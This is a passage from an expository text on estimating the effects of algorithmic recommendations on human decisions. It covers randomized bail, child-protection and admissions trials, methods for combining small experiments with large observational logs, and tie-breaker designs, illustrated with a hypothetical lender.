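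The lender should record every eligible case's probability of selection at the time of the draw, including for cases that were not selected. It should also keep the original result of the draw even if someone later reverses it. Without recorded probabilities, an analyst would have to estimate them, as with an ordinary log.

With more than two options, the log should also record what else could have been chosen. In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) study recommendation systems and chatbots that choose content partly at random. They propose logging at least one item that the system could have shown but did not, and the ratio of its probability to that of the item shown. They prove that these two additions identify the average effect of a feature of the content, such as a friendly tone, even if unrecorded facts about users affect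 both their preferences and the items the system considers.

The reason is that, once the pair of items is fixed, chance alone determines which one the user sees. A lender that randomizes between several loan sizes could do the same by logging one size it did not offer and the relative probability of the two sizes. If the lottery simply reverses one refusal in ten, the only alternative to refusal is approval, and the ratio of their probabilities is 9 to 1.

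### The Dane County trial

Courts can rarely release people at random against a judge's decision. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers instead randomized whether the judge saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses age and criminal history to score the risk that an arrestee will miss court or commit a new crime, and flags a raised risk of violence. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which means release without a deposit.

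Ben-Michael and colleagues analyze 1,891 first arrests. They exclude later arrests of the same people to make it more plausible that one case does not affect another. Their main outcome is a new crime, which was recorded for 25% of the arrestees.

The table shows invented results for 1,000 cases in each half of such a trial.

| Tool recommends | Judge's decision and result | Recommendation shown | Not shown |
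|---|---|---|---|
| Release (650 cases) | Released, no new crime | 460 | 450 |
| | Released, new crime | 105 | 110 |
| | Cash bail (harsh override) | 85 | 90 |
| Cash bail (350 cases) | Released, no new crime (lenient override) | 100 | 130 |
| | Released, new crime (lenient override) | 35 | 40 |
| | Cash bail | 215 | 180 |

The judge can make two kinds of error. A wrong release frees someone who then commits a crime. The log contains 140 of these with the recommendation and 150 without. Unnecessary bail is bail imposed on someone who would have committed no crime if released, and these people can't be identified from the log.

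The difference in unnecessary bail is still identified. Let q be the share of arrestees who would commit no crime if released. The judge either releases these people or imposes bail on them, so in each half of the trial

unnecessary bail = q − share released without a new crime

Random assignment makes q the same in both halves, apart from chance, so it disappears when the analyst subtracts one half from the other. In the example, the judge released 560 people who committed no crime when the recommendation was shown and 580 when it was not. Showing it therefore led to 20 more cases of unnecessary bail, whether q is 70% or 80%. If unnecessary bail is c times as costly as a wrong release, then

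change in cost = change in wrong releases − c × change in releases without a new crime

which is −10 + 20c per 1,000 cases here. Showing the recommendation helps only if c is below one half. The judge can have any amount of private information, because the calculation never compares people the judge released with people who got bail.

This requires that the recommendation affects arrestees only through the judge's decision. According to the final report on the trial, prosecutors and defence lawyers saw the assessment at the same time as the judge. The estimate therefore includes any effect the assessment had on their arguments, and a defence lawyer could have told the client about the assessment.

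### Why the algorithm alone gets only bounds

Neither half of the trial let the tool decide, so q no longer cancels in this way. In the cases where the recommendation was hidden, the disagreements between the tool and the judge are 170 lenient overrides, whose outcomes are known, and 90 harsh overrides, whose outcomes are not. Let h be the number of those 90 people who would have committed a crime if released.

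The other half of the trial narrows the range for h slightly. Of the 650 people there whom the tool would release, the judge released 460 who committed no new crime, so at most 190 would offend. When the recommendation was hidden, the judge released 110 people whom the tool would also release and who went on to offend, which leaves h between 0 and 80.

The tool would impose unnecessary bail on 130 people whom the judge released, and avoid it for 90 − h people. The net increase is 40 + h, which is between 40 and 120, so the tool would impose more unnecessary bail than the judge whatever the missing outcomes are. The change in wrong releases is h − 40, which is between −40 and +40. Ignoring sampling error, the judge is at least as good as the tool if c is 1 or more. If c is less than 1, which of them is better depends on h.

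The bounds are narrow because the tool is harsher than the judge, so most disagreements are lenient overrides with known outcomes. The bounds would be much wider if the tool were more lenient than the judge.

### What the trial found

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in wrong releases, unnecessary bail or total errors when the judge saw the recommendation. The best rule they found for when to show the recommendation limits it to arrestees with the violence flag and relatively high scores on the other two risks, and lowers the error rate by about 1 percentage point.

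The tool alone would have imposed significantly more unnecessary bail than the judge. Differences in wrong releases were generally not significant. The judge was clearly better if unnecessary bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a wrong release. At lower ratios neither was clearly better, and the tool alone was not clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. The comparison was inconclusive for white arrestees and for women.

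People who consider a new crime worse than an unnecessary bail order would choose a ratio below 1, where the trial's results are inconclusive. The paper's summary claim that replacing the judge with the tool worsens classification therefore applies only to people who give heavy weight to avoiding unnecessary bail.

The researchers used the same bounds to test Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, as a replacement for the judge. It too was harsher than the judge, imposing unnecessary bail more often. The model is now far out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but it shows that analysts can use an old trial to evaluate any rule whose decisions they can compute for the logged cases.

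These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the final results, from cases randomized between mid-2017 and the end of 2019. Making the assessment available moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the assessment was available and 58% when it was not. The rate of new crime was almost the same, at 28% with the assessment and 27% without it. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

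The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* mentions that the county changed the timing of first court appearances early in the research. This change could have ruined a before-and-after comparison, but in a randomized trial it affects both groups alike.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations for the lack of effect. The tool sorted people poorly, since those with high and low scores missed court at similar rates. Bail also seems to have deterred few people, as the researchers estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail.

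If that is right, crime rates would barely change even if the tool helped the judge choose whom to release, so the final comparison of crime rates can't replace the analysis of errors, in which a reduction in unnecessary bail would count as an improvement. Ben-Michael and colleagues' listed publications don't include an analysis of errors in the full data.

### Why two bail studies seem to disagree

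Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, while in Dane County the algorithm looked worse than the judge. Much of the conflict arises because the two studies compare judges and algorithms differently. Angelova and colleagues move the algorithm's cutoff to match each judge's own release rate. In the Dane County study, Ben-Michael and colleagues use the recommendations as issued, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. A harsher rule tends to impose more unnecessary bail even if it ranks people well. In the invented trial, the tool would release 650 people and the unaided judge 730, so moving the tool's cutoff to release 80 more might remove its excess of unnecessary bail.

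The same-rate comparison also avoids having to weigh the two errors, whereas the Dane County verdict depends on the cost ratio.

But the choice of comparison cannot fully explain the difference between the two results, because the other city's judges also appear to have done worse than the recommendations as issued. The tools probably differ in quality, since the other city's recommendations separated released defendants by risk, whereas Dane County's scores barely did. The Dane County analysis also covers only one judge, who could resemble the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm in the other city.

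Results can differ widely from place to place. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a trial of the same assessment in Utah, covering 9,855 first arrests in four counties where judges decide from written files without a hearing. These judges were harsher than the tool. Harsh overrides made up 52.7% of all cases when judges did not see the recommendation and 46.1% when they did.

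With so many harsh overrides, bounds on the tool's performance without judges would be wide. Imai and colleagues instead collected the material the judges saw, including the officers' written accounts of the arrests, which makes the assumption of no unlogged confounding more plausible.

A same-rate comparison in Dane County would show how much of the disagreement comes from the cutoff. It would still give only bounds, because the tool would release some people on whom the judge imposed bail.

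### Child protection teams with and without a score

Showing an algorithm's output had clearer benefits in a trial at a US child protection agency. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) randomized which of 4,681 reported families' cases came with access to a risk score. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For cases in the treatment group, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. They looked it up in at least 73% of decisions.

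The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records, which do not depend on whether the agency investigates, so comparing the two groups avoids selective labels. Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, although teams investigated about the same share of families with or without it. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also narrowed, but those changes were not statistically significant.

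The teams investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those in better health, rather than simply investigating more children with high scores. Their discussion notes suggest that the score drew their attention to information it did not contain, such as recent changes in the family. It may also have saved them time searching through old records. They could then consider whether an investigation would help, whereas the score predicted only foster care.

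The results may differ from those in Dane County because an investigation can lead to protection for a child, whereas bail there apparently changed few people's behaviour. The studies also differ in the tool, the staff and the use of group discussion, so neither result predicts what would happen in another agency. Grimon and Mills registered the trial in advance, though it is part of a research programme that the tool's developer co-leads.

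The tool gives a score rather than a recommendation, so the analyst must choose a rule, such as investigating every family above a certain score, before counting any decision as an override. The researchers could not let the algorithm decide alone, for legal and practical reasons, so they bounded how well it would have done. They separately tested whether a mandatory threshold would help. They conclude that workers with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This conclusion needs more assumptions than the 21% reduction, which comes directly from the random assignment.

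### Randomizing which score admissions officers see

An organisation that already shows scores in every case can randomize which of two models supplies them. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* did this with 19,545 applications to a selective US university in the 2022 admissions cycle. The researchers trained two models of similar accuracy on slightly different past data. For each applicant, they showed the score from one of the two models, chosen with equal probability, because deliberately giving some applicants an unfavourable score would have been unethical.

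The models gave different scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, to 14,305 applicants. Because the researchers recorded both scores, they could tell whether officers saw the higher or the lower one for each of these applicants. If an applicant's scores were 8 and 5, officers were equally likely to see either. Without the unshown score, the researchers would have known only which model was used for each applicant, and neither model gave higher scores on average.

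Showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. The researchers conclude that the choice of score largely did not affect officers' decisions. But the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 points, and officers who saw the lower score admitted only about 4% of these applicants. The data are therefore compatible both with no effect and with the higher score raising an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter.

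## Combining a small randomized sample with a large log

The lender now has two default-rate estimates for the 400 applicants whom its officers refused against the recommendation. The estimate from the log, adjusted by risk band, is that 9.75% of them would have defaulted, with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. The estimate from the 40 randomized loans is 15%, with a standard error of about 5.6 points. The override value is +74 units if the log estimate is right and +200 if the experimental estimate is right.

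The log's estimate is precise but may be biased, because the officers may have refused worse risks than they approved. The experiment avoids this bias, but its estimate is so noisy that a single extra default would raise the override value by 60 units. If the lender averages the two estimates, it accepts some bias in return for less noise than in the experiment alone. The usual measure of this trade-off is the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance.

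The lottery drew from the same refused applicants that the log describes, so the two estimates can differ only by chance or because the log's adjustment is wrong. Colnet, Mayer and colleagues (2020) call this a nested design in *Causal inference methods for combining randomized trials and observational studies*. If the lender had run the lottery at only one branch or a year later, the estimates could also differ because the applicants were different.

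### The best weight when the size of the bias is known

Let w be the weight on the log and 1 − w the weight on the experiment. Let b be the log's bias, and let s_L and s_E be the two standard errors. The estimates use different loans, so their errors are independent, and

mean squared error = w²b² + w²s_L² + (1 − w)²s_E²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = s_E² / (b² + s_L² + s_E²)

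The formula requires the size of the bias but not its direction. A lender that knew both would subtract the bias from the log's estimate. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) of each approach in percentage points.

| Size of the log's bias | Best weight on the log | Log alone | Experiment alone | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 99% | 0.6 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 points | 88% | 2.1 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
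| 5 points | 56% | 5.0 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| 10 points | 24% | 10.0 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

On their own, the 7,600 ordinary loans in the log give a more accurate estimate than the 40 randomized loans, as long as the log's bias is below about 5.6 points.

### Why the bias is hard to estimate

The lender can estimate the bias by subtracting the experiment's default rate from the log's, which gives −5.25 points. This difference includes the noise of both estimates, so its standard error is about 5.7 points and its 95% interval runs from −16.4 to +5.9 points. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues point out in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (2022) that when the two estimates are independent, the bias is at least as hard to estimate as the original quantity.

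The raw squared difference, 27.6, is on average too large an estimate of b², because noise alone would make it average about 32 even if the log were unbiased. If we use it in the formula anyway, the weight on the log is 53%, the combined default rate is 12.2%, and the override value is about +133.

Another option is to subtract that noise first. Since 27.6 − 32.2 is negative, the method then sets the bias to zero, relies almost wholly on the log, and estimates the override value at about +75. The same data can thus give +133 or +75, depending on whether the noise is subtracted. Subtracting it is also risky, because if the log's bias were 5.25 points, the method would still set it to zero in about half of all samples.

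For a single quantity, no method of combining the log with the experiment has a lower mean squared error than the experiment alone at every level of bias in the log's estimate. Oberst and colleagues prove that the raw-difference method's mean squared error is at most 2.25 times the experiment's when the two estimates are independent.

### Testing for agreement and then pooling

Many analysts first test whether the two estimates differ significantly. If they do, the analyst uses only the experiment, and otherwise pools the two as if the log were unbiased. The lender's estimates differ by 0.92 standard errors (p = 0.36), so it would pool them and report +75.

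This treats a failure to detect bias as evidence that there is none. With these standard errors, the difference would have to exceed 11 points to be significant. If the log's bias were 10 points, the test would miss it more than half the time, and the pooled override value would then be wrong by about 240 units.

A single default can also change the estimate abruptly. If 9 of the 40 borrowers had defaulted, the test would have narrowly allowed pooling, and the estimate would have been +76. If 10 had defaulted, the test would have rejected the log, and the estimate would have been +440.

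Soft-thresholding avoids this jump. It pools the estimates when they are close and otherwise moves the experiment's estimate towards the log's estimate by a fixed number of standard errors. At the same threshold, 10 defaults would give +119 instead of +440.

Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023), in *Adapting to Misspecification*, compare these methods using two estimates of how newspapers affect voter turnout. At a moderate level of bias, testing and then pooling had a mean squared error 75% higher than that of the unbiased estimate alone. Soft-thresholding with a tuned threshold, and a related optimal method, had errors 29–39% higher when the bias was large and about 40% lower when there was none. They advise extra care when the unbiased estimate is far noisier than the other. This applies to the lender, whose experiment has about 90 times the variance of the log.

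Simulations by Oberst and colleagues also show that pooling does most harm at moderate levels of bias. With two equally precise estimates, the raw-difference method beat the experiment alone until the bias reached about two standard errors. Most methods did worst when the bias was between three and five standard errors, which is large enough to matter but still hard to detect.

They recommend simulating one's own problem before combining the data. Their example imitates a blood pressure trial with 9,361 patients and adds a log of 100,000 patients. In the log, kidney disease affects who gets the treatment but is not recorded. Combining the data helped when kidney disease changed the odds of treatment by a factor of less than about 2.7, and made little difference when the factor was larger.

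Yang, Lin and colleagues (*Cross-Validated Causal Inference*, 2025) fit one model to the experimental and logged data together. They choose the log's weight by cross-validation, testing each candidate weight on experimental cases held out of the fitting. If the lender split 40 loans into five parts, each would hold 8 loans and about one default, so the choice of weight would still be very noisy.

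### What to report

A valid confidence interval for a combined estimate requires some limit on the log's bias. In *Introducing the b-value*, Lin, Bickel and Ding (2026) calculate an interval for each possible limit instead of choosing one. They recommend soft-thresholding, partly because its interval stays finite however large the bias is. The table applies their method to the lender, treating the 240 units from lenient overrides as known.

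| Largest bias allowed in the log's default rate | 95% interval for the override value |
|---|---|
| 0 points | +43 to +108 |
| 2 points | +3 to +148 |
| 4 points | −43 to +194 |
| Any (experiment alone) | −66 to +466 |

The b-value is the limit at which the interval first includes zero. The lender's is about 2.1 points, or 0.38 of the experiment's standard error, the unit Lin and colleagues use. A reader can therefore conclude that the overrides made money if they believe the log's 9.75% is within about 2 points of the truth, but not if they think it could be off by more than that.

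A careful analyst would report +74 and +200 separately with their intervals, then the difference between the two default rates with its interval, and the b-value. The analyst can then add a combined figure, if they state the weight on the log and chose the method before seeing the outcomes. Reporting only +133, or only +75, would hide how much the answer depends on that method.

These intervals allow for bias in either direction. But if officers' private information is useful, the log's default rate is too low, and averaging would bias the combined estimate downward. The lender would do better to use the log's estimate as a lower limit, which is about +51 units after allowing for sampling error (one-sided, 95%).

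### Shrinkage across many groups

Combining the data is safer when the lender has many quantities to estimate. Suppose it runs the lottery in 20 branches and wants a default rate for each. If the log is unbiased, the squared difference between the log and lottery estimates for one branch has a standard error about 1.4 times its mean. For the average over 20 branches, the ratio is about 0.3. The lender can therefore use all the branches together to estimate how biased the log tends to be, even if it couldn't do so from any one branch.

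Rosenman, Basse and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators*, move every group's experimental estimate the same fraction of the way towards the log. With equally important groups, that fraction is

λ = average variance of the experimental estimates / average squared difference between the two sources

If each branch's experiment has a standard error of 10 points and the squared differences average 250, λ is 100/250, or 0.4. A branch with 25% in the experiment and 10% in the log would then get a combined estimate of 19%. The method caps λ at 1. If the lender used the formula for its single default rate, λ would exceed 1 before the cap, and the estimate would be the log's +74.

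Rosenman and colleagues prove that if no group accounts for more than a quarter of the total experimental variance, the uncapped estimator has a lower expected total error than the experiment alone, however biased the log is. This condition requires at least four groups, so the lender's two risk bands are too few. The guarantee applies only to the total error, so the estimate for a particular branch can still get worse.

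The method assumes that the true effect in each group is the same in both sources, which a nested lottery makes plausible. The researchers also suggest working out which sensitivity parameter would justify the chosen λ. A parameter of 1.01, for example, would mean treating the log as almost completely trustworthy, and an analyst who finds that unreasonable can use a smaller weight or ignore the log.

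### Learning how the log is wrong

*Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding* (Kallus, Puli and Shalit, 2018) uses the experiment to correct the log. For the lender, the method has three steps.

1. Fit a model of default to the approved applicants in the log.
2. For each randomized borrower, subtract the model's prediction from the actual outcome.
3. Fit a simple function of the logged features to these errors, and add it to the model's predictions.

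The simplest correction is to add a constant to every refused applicant's predicted default rate. The constant estimated from the 40 loans is 5.25 points, which raises the low-risk band from 3% to 8.25% and the middle band from 12% to 17.25%. On these figures, the officers lost about 50 units by refusing people in the low-risk band and gained about 10 by refusing people in the middle band.

The corrected average is 15%, with the experiment's standard error, so the lender learns nothing new about the overall value. The log adds an estimate of the difference between the bands, which is right only if the log's estimates are off by the same amount in both.

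Kallus and colleagues allow the correction to vary linearly with the features. This assumption is weaker than no unlogged confounding, which would require the correction to be zero everywhere. They prove that the corrected estimates converge to the truth if the correction really is linear, even for kinds of cases the experiment left out. However, data from a limited range of cases cannot show whether the same linear relationship holds outside that range. For example, if officers learn different things about applicants with large debts, a correction fitted to applicants with small debts will give misleading estimates for them.

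The correction for refused applicants is an estimate of δ(X), the difference in default rates that analysts have to assume in a sensitivity analysis, so an experiment can help them set the sensitivity parameter. In the lender's experiment, refused applicants defaulted at 1.5 times the rate predicted from the log, with an exact 95% interval for this ratio of about 0.6 to 3.1. Using that interval as the limit for the same 400 people adds nothing to the experiment. But the lender could use it for next year's log, or for branches that had no lottery, if it believes that officers' private information is about as good in those cases.

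Yu, Karmakar and colleagues (2024), in *Using a Two-Parameter Sensitivity Analysis Framework*, address the related problem that a small trial may not represent the general population and a large log may have hidden confounding. They apply their method to primate records to study the effects of lactation on maternal health.

### Using the log only to reduce noise

The lender can also benefit from the log without trusting it, by applying the doubly robust correction to the randomized loans:

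estimate = average prediction for the 400 + average of (outcome − prediction) for the 40

A lottery chose the 40 borrowers, so the estimate is unbiased even if the log is badly confounded, provided the lender did not use those borrowers' outcomes to fit the model.

The gain depends on how well the model predicts individual outcomes. If the predictions explain a share R² of the variation in outcomes among refused applicants, and are not systematically too extreme or too moderate, the variance of the estimate falls by about R². An R² of 0.2 would lower the standard error from 5.6 to about 5.0 points, the same as having 50 randomized loans instead of 40. The lender's two risk bands have an R² of only about 0.01, so they would hardly help. This method is the safest way to use the log, but with rare outcomes such as default it usually reduces the number of randomized cases needed only slightly.

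### Where to spend the randomized cases

The log can help the lender plan the lottery without biasing the result. Suppose the lender can afford 40 randomized approvals. If band k has N_k refused applicants, of whom a share p_k would default, and the lottery approves n_k of them, the variance of the estimated d is

Σ N_k² × p_k(1 − p_k) / n_k

For a fixed number of loans, this is smallest when n_k is proportional to N_k × √(p_k(1 − p_k)). With the log's default rates, that means 6 loans in the low-risk band and 34 in the middle band. If those rates are right, the standard error of the override value is about 109 units, compared with 133 for 20 loans in each band. If they are wrong, the estimate loses some precision but remains unbiased, as long as the lender weights each loan by the inverse of its chance of selection.

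When loans differ in size, N_k should be an amount of money instead of a number of people. A band with 30 refused business loans, each ten times the usual size, then gets the same weight as one with 300 ordinary loans.

The lender should also consider which results could change its decisions. Refusals in the low-risk band break even only if refused applicants default more than five times as often as approved ones, compared with 1.4 times as often in the middle band. Forty loans in the middle band are therefore much more likely to produce a result that changes the lender's decisions.

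Randomization is most informative for applicants over a debt limit, because the log has no repayment records for them. But the algorithm and the officers both refuse these applicants, so they do not affect the override value. The lender should include them only if it might drop the limit. The test can be expensive. If the lender made loans to 40 of them and 30% defaulted, it would lose 32 units.

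*Designing Experiments Toward Shrinkage Estimation* (2022) goes further and plans the experiment to complement a log that the analyst will later combine with it. In its simulations, using the log both to plan the experiment and to estimate effects improves precision. The gains are smaller when the analyst uses the log only for planning.

### Tie-breaker designs

A tie-breaker design randomizes only the cases near a cutoff. Suppose the lender reviews applications with a predicted risk of 10% or more. It could instead review everyone above 12%, approve everyone below 8% automatically, and choose by lottery which applications between 8% and 12% to review. According to Liu and colleagues, such lotteries can arise when limited capacity forces an agency to choose among people at the threshold. In an early example, researchers evaluated a programme that sent benefit claimants to mandatory re-employment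 services based on their predicted length of unemployment.

Within the band, the lender can compare reviewed and unreviewed applications directly, with no assumption about how results change with the score. Cases outside the band can add precision, but only through a model. Suppose scores are evenly spread around the cutoff, and results follow parallel straight lines with and without review. If the lender randomizes the middle share q of cases, the variance of the estimated effect, relative to randomizing everyone, is

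1 / (1 − ¾(1 − q²)²)

| Share of cases randomized | Relative variance | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None (regression discontinuity) | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| All | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A narrow band therefore adds little precision if the lines are straight. Its main benefit is that the comparison within the band remains valid even if they are not. A wider band gives more precision and covers more kinds of case, but it requires the lender to randomize more applications that it would rather decide by score.
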